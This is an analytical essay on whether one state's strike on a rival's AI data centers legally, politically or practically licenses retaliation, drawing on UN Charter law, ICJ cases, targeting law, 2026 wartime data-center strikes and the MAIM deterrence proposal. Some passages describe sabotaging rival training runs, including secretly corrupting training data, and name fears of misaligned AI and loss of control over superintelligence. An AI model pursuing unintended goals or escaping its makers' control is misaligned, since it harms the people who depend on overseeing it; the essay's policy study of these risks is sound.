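# Whether striking a rival's AI data centers would license strikes on one's own

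## What it means for one strike to license another

An AI data center is a building or campus of networked computers that train and run AI models. Since 2025 strategists have openly discussed when one country might sabotage or bomb another's data centers, and in 2026 armed forces hit commercial data centers in two wars, one in the Gulf and one between Russia and Ukraine. Such attacks raise the question of whether destroying a rival's data center makes it more acceptable, or just more likely, for the rival to destroy one in return.

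Two states, A and B, are at peace. A company in B is about to train a new AI model in a very large data center. A's government fears that the model will be a breakthrough that lets B dominate A, so it destroys the data center with missiles. B was not about to attack anyone. B's government now considers destroying A's largest training data center. Does A's strike license B's?

If state A strikes state B's AI data centers, that could license B to strike A's in three senses. The first is legal, meaning that international law allows B's strike. The second is political, meaning that other governments accept B's strike, or at least decline to punish it, whether or not they consider it legal. The third is practical, meaning that B's leaders now judge striking better than holding back, but would not have done so before A's strike.

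A's strike on B's data center can give B a right to use force without making A's data center a lawful target. Suppose B responds at once, while A is preparing a second salvo, by bombing the base that launched the missiles. B probably has a good legal case, because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a right of self-defense for the victim of an armed attack. B would have the same case if A had bombed a steelworks, so the case doesn't depend on A having treated data centers as acceptable targets.

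Now suppose B waits six months, during which A makes no further threats, and then destroys A's data center in retaliation. Punishment is hard to justify as self-defense, so B has probably broken the law. Many governments might still not object, because they think A started the conflict.

B could also have law and sympathy on its side and still not strike back, because A has nuclear weapons or because A could hit B's four other data centers. The threshold for striking can fall even when law and opinion play no part. If B's planners had never put data centers on a target list, for example, A's strike has shown them that striking one works.

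In *A more secure world* (2004), a panel convened by the UN Secretary-General distinguished law from acceptance, writing that collective security depends both on whether decisions are legal and on whether people see them as resting on solid evidence and good reasons. The panel wanted the Security Council to ask five questions before authorizing force: whether the threat is serious, whether the real purpose is to avert it, whether anything short of force would work, whether the force is the minimum necessary, and whether acting is likely to do no more harm than not acting. B's delayed strike fails the second test because it averts nothing. It might still win sympathy, so even the panel's idea of legitimacy doesn't quite capture what governments will tolerate.

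### What A destroys, and why

Training, the long computation that produces a model, takes an enormous amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years. Companies therefore pack specialized chips close together so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia cabinet, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 of them and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical cabinet in an ordinary data center. Air can't carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and large outdoor chillers release the heat. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs roughly as much electricity as Seattle, $32 billion in construction and equipment, and about two years to build. By July 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI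 data centers with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

A can easily find B's data center because the chillers show up on satellite images, but it will have more trouble learning what happens inside. Epoch AI points out that outsiders often can't be sure who is using the compute in a finished data center, let alone what a training run will produce. A's evidence for its fear is therefore likely to be weak, and the UN panel's first test requires the threat to be clear as well as serious.

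Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), explains that data centers are tempting targets because they are big and can't move, which makes them hard to defend, and take so much money and labor to build that they are hard to replace. Many also run ordinary services. Two of the sites that Ukraine hit, which belong to the Russian internet company Yandex, hosted everyday cloud services alongside AI, and the strikes left Russians struggling to send emails and make payments. A's strike on a "training" data center could do the same to people in B who have no connection to the model. Martin adds that Yandex's supercomputers ran on American-designed chips that Russia can't easily buy again. Destroying one data center in return for another is therefore not necessarily an even trade, because B loses far more if A can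 reorder its chips and B can't.

A state might strike a rival's AI data centers because it fears what the rival is building. In the best-known account, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a rival's bid for AI far beyond human ability threatens other states because the rival can dominate them if it keeps control of the system and endangers everyone if it loses control. They expect states to sabotage such projects and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the same two motives, a rival's strategic advantage and a rival's misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The fear could motivate a strike even if it were mistaken. Several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, and *Demonstrating Restraint*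 (2026) warns that adversaries may be tempted into preventive conflict if they fear the strategic consequences of the United States getting such AI well before other countries do.

A's two fears about B also apply to A, unless A gives up the AI training it denied to B. With B's data center gone, A probably leads, so B now has at least as much reason to fear domination as A had. And if A feared that B would lose control of its model, A's own training runs pose the same danger.

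A would also have options well short of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder that begins with espionage, then covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run. The next rungs are open cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply, then physical attacks, then wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds interference with supply chains and satellites, and propaganda that feeds local anger at data centers and the power and water projects they need.

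The scenario uses a missile because it leaves much less room for doubt than sabotage does. Nobody can cite or respond to an attack they don't know about, and training runs can fail on their own, so sabotage can go unnoticed. B might also blame A for an ordinary failure and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

### Answering A and copying A

A's strike on B could lead to a strike by B through reciprocity or precedent, which people often confuse. Reciprocity means treating another state as it has treated you. The encyclopedia article *Reciprocity in International Relations* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes it as commonly "responding in kind to the actions of another." It needs no legal theory and is directed only at the original attacker, so B strikes A because A struck B. A precedent is an earlier act that others cite, or treat in practice, as a reason to accept a similar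 one, and anyone can use it against anyone. State C, which has no part in the quarrel, might bomb a neighbor's data center and cite A's strike.

B can also use A's strike as a precedent, but only by adopting A's argument, which would let B destroy A's data centers because the next model A trains there might be dangerous. Doing so helps to undermine the rule against preventive strikes. If B claims self-defense or retaliation instead, it can still maintain that A's argument was wrong, which leaves the rule intact.

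The UN panel considered the claim that a state may strike at a real but not yet imminent danger without going to the Security Council. It noted the argument that some threats are so terrible that nobody can risk waiting until they become imminent. The panel answered that a state with good arguments and good evidence should take them to the Council, and that if the Council refuses, there is by definition still time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. For everyone else's sake, it would not accept unilateral prevention as legal: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

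A could reply that B, or a friend of B, might hold a veto on the Council, and that "by definition still time" is less reassuring when the danger is a breakthrough whose date nobody can predict, after which acting may be impossible. The panel itself conceded that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive. But every government with a frightening rival, including B, could make the same reply, so it confirms the panel's worry more than it removes it.

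The same concern came up before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defense think tank, saw a strong case for preventive war, but its paper *Preemption in Iraq* listed the risk that other countries could misuse the precedent in later conflicts. Such misuse would be the same kind of copying as State C's. Both this warning and the panel's are forecasts, and neither includes a count of cases in which it came true.

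Reciprocity is easier to observe, because leaders tend to announce it. After Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data center in October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters that Russia had been striking Ukraine's data centers and that "we always respond in kind" (Hyatt 2026, *We always respond in kind*, Kyiv Independent). He also said that Ukraine does not retaliate against children and never will. So even a government that says it always responds in kind chooses which of its enemy's acts to return, and its choice shows which ones it thinks it can justify.

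Copying is much harder to prove. Iranian drones had struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf seven months earlier, and the Lebanese digital rights group SMEX warned that this could begin a "dangerous new precedent." Those strikes may have made the Yandex strikes easier to contemplate, but Zelensky pointed to what Russia had done to Ukraine, which is enough to explain the decision on its own.

### Peace and war

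Because A struck B in peacetime, to stop a danger that might arise later, international lawyers would first ask whether A had any right to use force at all. When two states are already at war, the narrower question is whether a particular building is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Just Security, a law and policy journal, examined that question after the attacks on Amazon. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense institute RUSI, distinguishes a data center run by a military, which is a lawful target, from one that a cloud company runs for civilian customers, which the law protects. That distinction is harder to apply when soldiers and civilians share the same machines.

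A wartime strike can set only a limited precedent. Even if every government accepted it, it would show only that a data center may be a target once fighting has begun, not that fear of a rival's next AI model is a reason to start fighting. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the Gulf attacks of March 1 the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centers in a military operation. Those attacks came after hostilities had begun.

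War also lowers the practical threshold for striking any new kind of target, including data centers, because the two sides are already bombing each other and the strike adds little risk of starting a new conflict. The record of attacks on nuclear facilities fits this. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) found that most such attacks since 1941 had happened during wars. The only two it counted in peacetime were Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, and both followed earlier wars between the parties. The count stops in January 2012, before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Still, it suggests that A's strike in the scenario is of the rarer, peacetime kind.

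The strategy scholar OBrien (2026) predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that after the Yandex strikes, data centers will count as legitimate strategic targets, and that all sides will almost certainly attack them even in conflicts short of war. OBrien may be right, but made the prediction within days of the strikes and based it on how useful such attacks are in wartime. A state at peace would instead have to decide whether stopping a training run is worth a war.

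### What the evidence points to

If state A strikes state B's AI data centers, any legal right B has to strike A's comes from being the victim of an attack, not from A's example. A's strike also weakens its protests against a similar strike by B and makes B more likely to treat data centers as targets. The wars of 2026 are the best evidence for this. No state is publicly known to have destroyed another's AI training data center in peacetime, so the answer for that scenario rests on analogy.

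Of the available analogies, attacks on nuclear programs come closest to A's motive. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* examines every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It finds that attackers were driven by fear of what the target might do with the bomb, and that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them. If the same holds for AI, B's decision to strike may depend more on its fear of A's next model than on whether A's strike licensed one. But Iraq and Syria, whose nuclear facilities were attacked, were much weaker than a rival AI power would be, so their responses are a poor guide to what B could do.

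The strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia involved data centers, but they differ from the case considered here because the states concerned were already fighting and nobody was trying to stop an AI breakthrough. Martin cites a Russian university's estimate that Russia trails the United States and China by three to five years, and expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global race. These cases can still show how quickly one side answers in kind and how other governments react.

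We can't predict what B will do from the law alone, since it only determines what B may do. The proposals for mutual sabotage are a useful record of what strategists expect, but they offer argument rather than evidence. What a government in B's position could reach depends partly on how exposed American data centers and Taiwanese chip factories are. The scenario leaves out the possibility that B can't reach A's data centers and instead hits the factories in Taiwan that make A's chips. That would harm people who did nothing to B, and a right of self-defense against A doesn't obviously cover it.

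## What international law permits after a first strike

Each strike in the scenario must pass two legal tests, one for using force at all and another, under the law of armed conflict, for the choice of target. A government acting in lawful self-defense can still commit a war crime by bombing a target that the law of armed conflict protects.

### Whether A may strike first

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. The exceptions are the other state's consent, authorization from the Security Council, and self-defense under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs." The state that strikes first has none of these. Its rival was training a model and hadn't attacked anyone.

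A would have to argue that the model amounted to an imminent attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before it can use force in self-defense, and the International Court of Justice expressed no view on this in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) because neither side had raised it. But A would struggle even if the law allows self-defense against an imminent attack. *Attacking Big Data*, by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen for West Point's Lieber Institute, accepts that it does, but finds it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI could count as an imminent attack on the United States. A lot has to happen between the end of a training run and an attack, including a decision by B to attack.

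The reply that A can't wait is an argument for preventive self-defense, which the United States developed into a doctrine after September 11, 2001, and which lawyers have contested ever since. The argument looks especially weak here because A has to predict what the model will be able to do and what B will do with it, and also that only force would stop B.

A would have a better legal case if it used sabotage instead of missiles. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting a rival's training data so that its model learns the wrong things probably wouldn't count as force. It could still be unlawful intervention if A did it to dictate B's choices. But only an armed attack triggers the right of self-defense, and the court in *Nicaragua* reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. So B could have no right to respond with missiles, even if the sabotage ruined the same model that a missile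 would have destroyed.

### What B has to show

Destroying a multibillion-dollar building on B's soil with missiles is almost certainly an armed attack. B may then use force, but only force that is a necessary and proportionate response to the attack. The most useful case on these limits is *Oil Platforms* (International Court of Justice, 2003), which Iran brought against the United States.

In October 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag. Three days later the US Navy shelled and blew up Iranian oil platforms. The following April a mine badly damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the navy attacked two more platform complexes. The United States called both operations self-defense, but the International Court of Justice rejected both claims.

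The United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and it couldn't. The satellite images were unclear, and the key witness, who said he had seen the missile pass overhead, testified ten years later. Investigators found mines with serial numbers matching Iranian ones near where the warship was hit, but the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive." B should have stronger evidence if it tracked A's missiles on radar, but will probably have weaker evidence if it merely suspects A of sabotaging a training run.

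The court also found that hitting the platforms wasn't necessary, so proof of an attack wouldn't have been enough. It allowed the United States no "measure of discretion" in judging necessity. The United States said that Iran used the platforms to track ships and coordinate attacks. But it had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and never about the platforms' military role, and it had hit one platform simply as a "target of opportunity."

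This makes it hard for B to reply in kind, because B has to explain how destroying A's data center would help stop A's attack. B can do that if A's missile forces run their targeting software there, but not if A only trains commercial models there, even though A struck the same kind of building.

The similarity between the two targets helps B argue only that its strike was proportionate. The court thought the 1987 attack might have been proportionate if it had been necessary. It thought the 1988 operation, which also destroyed two Iranian frigates, was out of proportion to one damaged ship and no deaths. Striking one data center in return for another might well be proportionate, but it would still not be lawful self-defense if it was unnecessary.

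B would have a weaker legal case for striking back if A had hit a data center abroad owned by one of B's companies. In *Oil Platforms*, the court did not treat an attack on an American-owned tanker under a foreign flag as an attack on the United States. By analogy, the victim of a strike on a foreign data center is the country where it is located. B could use force on that country's behalf only if the country declared itself attacked and asked for help, as *Nicaragua* requires.

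*Nicaragua* also deals with delayed responses. The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador against rebels whom Nicaragua had armed. The court found that the American operations weren't necessary because they began months after El Salvador had beaten back the rebels' main offensive. B's strike has the same problem because it follows six quiet months. B's best answer is that A's attack isn't over. If A has announced that it will destroy any replacement B builds, that threat supports B's claim to be in continuing danger. Even then, A's missiles are a more obvious target than its data center.

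The law doesn't allow B to punish A by force. It does allow countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make another state stop its violation or pay for the damage. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023) that countermeasures must be proportionate and can't involve force. B could suspend its obligations under a trade treaty until A paid for the data center, but it couldn't bomb A's data center for the same purpose, because Article 2(4) has no exception for retaliation.

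B's government may find this intolerable, because A broke the law and gained a lead in AI, while B is left with trade measures and a complaint to the Security Council, where A may have a veto. The usual defense of the rule, which may not persuade B if it is a great power, is that a right to punish would mostly benefit the states strong enough to use it. In *Nicaragua* the court quoted its own earlier warning that a right of forcible intervention would be "reserved for the most powerful States."

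### When a data center is a military objective

A's missiles also start an armed conflict, which in law requires only that one state engage in hostilities with another. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt in Just Security, makes this point and adds that the rules on targets then bind aggressor and victim equally. A's striking first therefore gives B no extra latitude in choosing targets.

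Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for treating an object as a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action, and an attack on it must bring the attacker a definite military advantage. States that never joined the Protocol accept this two-part test too. The contribution can come from the object's nature, location, purpose or use, and the advantage has to exist in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part is civilian, and neither side may attack it.

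A data center where armed forces process intelligence, plan operations or run AI systems clearly passes the first part. Klonowska and Schmitt contrast it with one that only stores personnel files on the park rangers of the US Army Corps of Engineers. That data center fails, even though the rangers work for an army organization.

Training is a harder case. Klonowska and Schmitt say that a data center doesn't become a lawful target just because it trained a model that the military later began using. The Intercept raised the question about an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana, whose 500,000 chips helped build Claude, the Anthropic model that US forces reportedly used to speed up air strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international law scholar, answered that past use doesn't matter, but that the site could be a target if it were currently training the model for military operations, for example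 by improving its ability to classify objects.

In the scenario, nobody has used B's model yet, so A would have to rely on "purpose," which means intended future use. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Schmitt says this requires evidence that would lead a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use. In his example, a warehouse of ordinary electronics that could go into drones stays civilian until the military buys the parts or someone otherwise commits them to military production. A general-purpose model in training is in much the same position, unless B's armed forces have arranged to use it.

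A would also have to show a *military* advantage. Staying ahead in AI is mostly an economic or political advantage, and any military benefit may be years away. So A's strike probably fails this test as well as the Charter's. For the same reasons, A's own commercial training runs don't make its data centers lawful targets for B.

Attackers often won't know what a data center is being used for. The prevailing view is that they must then treat it as civilian, and the Pentagon's manual on the law of war tells commanders to presume that it is. They can't bomb a data center to find out what it was for, though Iranian state television gave roughly that reason for the strikes on Amazon. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque even to the companies that run it. That opacity protects data centers legally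 but may endanger them in practice, because B's generals can't rule out military use either and may be less willing than lawyers to wait for evidence.

### Buildings that soldiers and civilians share

Many data centers serve both military and civilian customers. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloud companies may separate military data from civilian data only with software, such as access controls, while both rely on the same hardware.

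Suppose A's air force uses a twentieth of a data center to plan its strikes, and banks, shops and a hospital use the rest. On the majority view, the whole building is a military objective, however small the military share. The United States and Israel hold that the civilian servers lose their separate protection, so B must consider only the people inside and whatever stands nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that B must also count the damage to the civilian servers and look for a feasible way to spare them, such as hacking the air force's systems instead of bombing the building. On Schmitt's stricter minority view, if B can identify and hit only the air force's part, the rest remains civilian and B may not target it.

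Even on the American view, B can't treat a whole campus as a single target. In Schmitt's example of a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel, only those tanks are targets. Large AI data centers often have several separate halls, so B would need to know which ones the air force uses.

B must then satisfy the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule covers death, injury and physical damage but not inconvenience. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) cites a 2021 fire at one data center in Strasbourg that took 3.6 million web pages offline. Most of that disruption wouldn't count under the rule. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that losing access to a bank matters only if it leads to something like severe hunger, whereas losing medical services matters if it affects people's health.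 Lawyers haven't settled whether a system's loss of function counts as damage in itself, or whether data is an object that an attack can destroy.

Backups reduce the military gain that is weighed against harm to civilians. If A's air force keeps the same data in five places, destroying one of them gains B little and so justifies less civilian harm. Backups don't change the building's status as a target, though. UNIDIR likewise says that whether an attack offers a definite advantage doesn't depend on them.

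A also has a duty to take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians from attack, which could mean keeping military work out of shared buildings. South Korea has a separate data center for defense, and when North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. UNIDIR considers it an open question whether the duty requires strict physical separation.

### Retaliation and reprisal

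Once A and B are fighting, B may hit a lawful target for any reason, including revenge. In the Lieber Institute's *Retaliatory Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* (2024), Schmitt discussed Ukraine's attack on the Russian city of Belgorod, which came the day after a huge Russian bombardment. He wrote that if Ukraine was aiming at military objectives, its retaliatory motive was irrelevant, and the law required it to keep civilian harm proportionate and take precautions. So B could announce that it was destroying a military data center in retaliation for the attack on its own without making the strike unlawful under the law of armed conflict. The announcement would still hurt B's case under Article 51, which permits force for self-defense but not for punishment.

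In the narrower sense lawyers use, a "reprisal" is an act that would violate the law of armed conflict, but that a state commits to make its enemy stop violating the same law. B would need this argument only if A's data center was civilian. Under the strict conditions Schmitt lists, B must have tried everything else, give some form of warning, act in proportion to A's violation, and stop as soon as A complies. The decision must come from the highest level of government.

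B's case for a reprisal would fail at an earlier point. B could not justify one by showing that A started an illegal war, because that breaches the UN Charter rather than the law of armed conflict. It would have to show that A's strike hit a civilian object. It would also need reason to believe that the strike was one of a series, because a reprisal must aim to stop the enemy's violations. If A destroyed one data center and then did nothing for six months, B would have no continuing violation to stop.

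If A keeps bombing civilian data centers, what its rival may lawfully do in return depends on which treaties apply. Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. It binds Russia and Ukraine, and neither has made a reservation exempting itself from the ban. The United Kingdom reserved the right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or civilian objects with otherwise forbidden measures, after a formal warning. Egypt, France, Germany and Italy also made statements relevant to the ban.

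The United States, Israel and Iran never joined Additional Protocol I, which bans reprisals against civilian objects. Schmitt notes that the ban doesn't protect a non-party even from a state that did join. In a war between the United States and China, neither government could therefore rely on the Protocol to rule out reprisals against its civilian data centers. Each would have to rely on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, and the United States denies that customary law contains such a ban. Schmitt broadly agrees about objects, though not about people. On that view, a US government that kept bombing Chinese civilian data centers would expose American ones to lawful reprisals. This is the closest legal basis for treating one strike as a license for another, and it requires repeated violations and a prior warning.

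### The argument from America's own standard

If the United States were A, B's lawyers could instead argue that American data centers are lawful targets by the standard the United States applies to everyone else.

A rival would have several legal arguments for striking American data centers in return. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle under a contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, and the United States treats a building that soldiers and civilians share as wholly military. It also claims a right to attack "war-sustaining" objects, which help an enemy keep fighting even if they have no direct link to its forces. The standard example is oil for export, because the revenue pays for the war. The United States can hardly argue that data centers are off limits, since American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran in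 March 2026, as Hickey and colleagues note.

Klonowska and Schmitt are clear that a contract or other relationship with the military doesn't make a company's data centers lawful targets, because the particular building has to serve military action. Some American data centers plainly do. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions, or groups of data centers, for the Pentagon alone, one in Des Moines and one in Northern Virginia. Oracle has Pentagon-only sites in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia, and Amazon has some at undisclosed locations. In a war with the United States, these would probably be military objectives under any standard.

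The American view of shared buildings matters more for Google, which says that the Pentagon uses its general public cloud as well as separate networks cut off from the internet. Under that view, if B learned that a particular Google building was running military operations, it could destroy the building without counting the loss of the civilian servers inside. But B would have to learn this first, because the American standard also includes a presumption that a doubtful target is civilian. B can't rely on the permissive part of the standard without accepting that presumption.

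American rules also require contractors to store military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorizes otherwise. This makes an American company's data center in Virginia more likely to be a military objective than one in the Gulf.

The war-sustaining doctrine could reach much further, to data centers with no military customers. B could say that AI companies support the American economy and so the American war effort. The United States could answer that its government doesn't live off data centers the way some governments live off oil. But the Pentagon's manual also lists power stations as an example of war-sustaining targets, and B could argue that a modern economy depends on computing much as it depends on electricity. Schmitt reports that most states and commentators reject the whole doctrine because almost any business in a country at war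 could be said to sustain the war effort, and B's argument illustrates that problem.

Even a perfect match with American doctrine wouldn't make B's strike lawful, because a government can be wrong about the law. If B has always rejected the war-sustaining doctrine, it would be relying on a rule it believes doesn't exist. B gains a reply to American protests, which is more a political justification than a legal permission. It would have that reply whether or not the United States struck first, since the Pentagon's manual already contained these positions before any of the 2026 strikes. A first strike would make the reply more embarrassing for the United States. But these rules all concern targets in an existing war, so they give B no right to start one.

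### Whether a whole company can become a target

The argument would be far more dangerous if it let B target Amazon as a whole, rather than only an Amazon building that serves the Pentagon. Ukraine's attacks on Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, have started a debate about whether the argument can be extended to a whole company.

On the night of July 17, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit two Wildberries warehouses, killing eight employees and injuring more than 70. By late August, they had struck more than 20 of the company's roughly 200 warehouses. President Zelensky said at first that the warehouses supplied parts for drones and navigation equipment. He also called the campaign "long-range sanctions."

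Schmitt wrote when there had been only two strikes. He concluded that if Zelensky's claim about drone parts was true, the warehouses contributed to Russian military action. But he insisted that Ukraine had to assess each warehouse separately, because the legal test applies to individual objects, not to sectors, industries or networks.

Davit Khachatryan, writing five weeks later in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), thought the campaign no longer followed that rule. An attacker may sometimes assess the parts of an air defense system together because they jointly perform a military function, but Wildberries warehouses have only an owner in common. He also objected to the language of sanctions, which apply to companies and banks, whereas the law of armed conflict applies to things. Ukraine had also launched a cyberattack on the company's payment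 and customer service systems, which have nothing to do with drones, and this seemed to him to confirm that the target was the company.

Khachatryan says that Ukraine never alleged that the Russian state procured goods through the warehouses, only that a marketplace listed items that soldiers find useful. This seems somewhat inconsistent with his own account, which quotes Zelensky as saying that the centers were supplying the Russian military. Ukraine may also have unpublished evidence about particular warehouses, and Schmitt notes in his 2024 article that states have no duty to prove that their operations were lawful. Still, Khachatryan seems right that evidence about twenty warehouses can't establish the status of all 200, even if it might help a commander judge another one.

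A cloud company is a harder case than a retailer because its data centers can pass work to one another, and a customer may not know which building is doing it. A group of buildings that Microsoft reserves for the Pentagon looks more like Khachatryan's air defense system than a chain of warehouses. If the Pentagon has arranged for a civilian data center to take over military work when another fails, B could argue that the backup already has a military purpose. That argument could extend B's target list well beyond the buildings that soldiers use today. B would need evidence of the arrangement, though, and still couldn't use the argument to justify striking an Amazon data center with no such role.

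Khachatryan fears that every later belligerent will copy the use of sanctions language to justify strikes, because governments have already published long lists of companies explaining why each matters to an enemy's economy. When Ukraine went on to strike Yandex's data centers in October, Zelensky gave a different reason, that Russia had struck Ukraine's. Neither a sanctions listing nor an enemy's earlier strike is enough to make a building a military objective.

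### How a strike could change the law

States make customary law partly by what they do, so a strike that breaks a rule today could help create a new one. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that a new customary rule needs a settled practice and a belief among states that the law requires or allows that practice. A state that relies on a new right or exception can start to change the law only if other states share its view.

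The court then looked at how the United States had explained its interventions in other countries. American officials had cited those countries' ideology, armaments and foreign policy. The court treated these explanations as statements of policy rather than claims about the law, so they did not help create a new right to intervene.

What A says about its strike on B's data centers matters as much as the strike itself. A claims no legal right if it denies responsibility, or if it gives only a policy reason, such as that B's model was too dangerous to allow. The law begins to change only if A claims a legal right to destroy AI projects that threaten it, and other governments agree or at least don't object. Governments have often objected to this kind of claim. In Resolution 487, for example, the Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor.

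Ukraine's campaign shows how much state practice can accumulate without a legal claim. Khachatryan observes that Ukraine has acted on the American war-sustaining doctrine at scale but has never argued for it. The United States may also be moving toward using force without a legal claim. According to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the United States used to offer a legal defense for its uses of force, however strained, but stopped doing so in its 2026 war with Iran. If so, its strikes may greatly weaken respect for the rules while doing little to replace them.

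A few determined states can also hold up a change in customary international law that many others want. In 2000, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that customary law now banned reprisals against civilians. Britain rejected the tribunal's reasoning in its military manual as unconvincing and contrary to most state practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which would like such a ban, has claimed only that there is a trend toward one.

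One strike on a data center is therefore unlikely to change the law, but B's response could matter more. If B destroys A's data center and claims the same right that A claimed, two rival powers will have endorsed a right to attack dangerous AI projects, and neither could easily object when a third state used it. Other states could still reject that right, but those that depend on A or B for chips, cloud services or protection might stay silent. Their silence would make it easier for A and B to argue that the law had changed.

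## Proposals to threaten or permit strikes on AI data centers

International law gives a state no right to destroy another state's data center merely because it fears the model in training there. Some strategists want governments to threaten such attacks anyway, hoping to discourage reckless projects. Some AI safety researchers want a treaty that permits attacks on any country that tries to build a forbidden system. Under either proposal, a state that claims a right to attack other countries' data centers has to accept that those countries may attack its own.

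### How the threat should work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. The case for it starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the only state with such a system could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including weapons that disable an enemy's nuclear forces. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises wouldn't help, since American assurances of peaceful use wouldn't reassure Russia. Even the leading state's allies would have reason to fear that it might lose control of the system.

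Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any state would get so far ahead. When they wrote in 2025, China was only about six months behind the United States, and it could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could suddenly become a large one through "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next.

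Under MAIM, A would escalate in steps from spying to open attack, and only if B continued its project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that this could help because it gives B several chances to back down and lets A find out whether a mild attack is enough before trying a more severe one.

Hendrycks and his coauthors think this standoff will arise by itself but needs maintenance to stay stable. They think governments should tell each other which activities would provoke which attacks, and open their data centers to some form of inspection so that nobody attacks one that only runs a consumer chatbot. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold 2025) describes the plan as also calling for large data centers to be built in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Remote siting would also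 make it easier to attack A's or B's data centers lawfully once they had become military objectives, because the attacker would have less civilian harm to justify.

### Leaving one's own data centers open to attack

MAIM works only if each side can reach the other's data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja write that it "keeps rival ASI [artificial superintelligence] projects visible and vulnerable to each other." They advise states against hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. MIRI likewise assumes that the United States and China would each make the threat and face it.

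So under MAIM, B may sabotage A's data centers if A makes a bid for dominance, even if A has never attacked anyone.

If A destroys B's data center and keeps training its own model, then by A's own reasoning B should sabotage A's project next. A could escape this conclusion only by halting its project too, or by letting inspectors confirm that it was harmless. If A did either and B still bombed A's data center, B would be taking revenge, which MAIM doesn't justify.

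The United States might well be the first to give its rivals grounds for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on the advantages of AI-led research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that a US government commission proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI, and they quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If China wanted to justify sabotage, it could cite all of this as evidence of a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war." Current law doesn't support them, since training a model is not an armed attack, but if the US government adopted their view, it would find it hard to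 object when China applied it to American projects.

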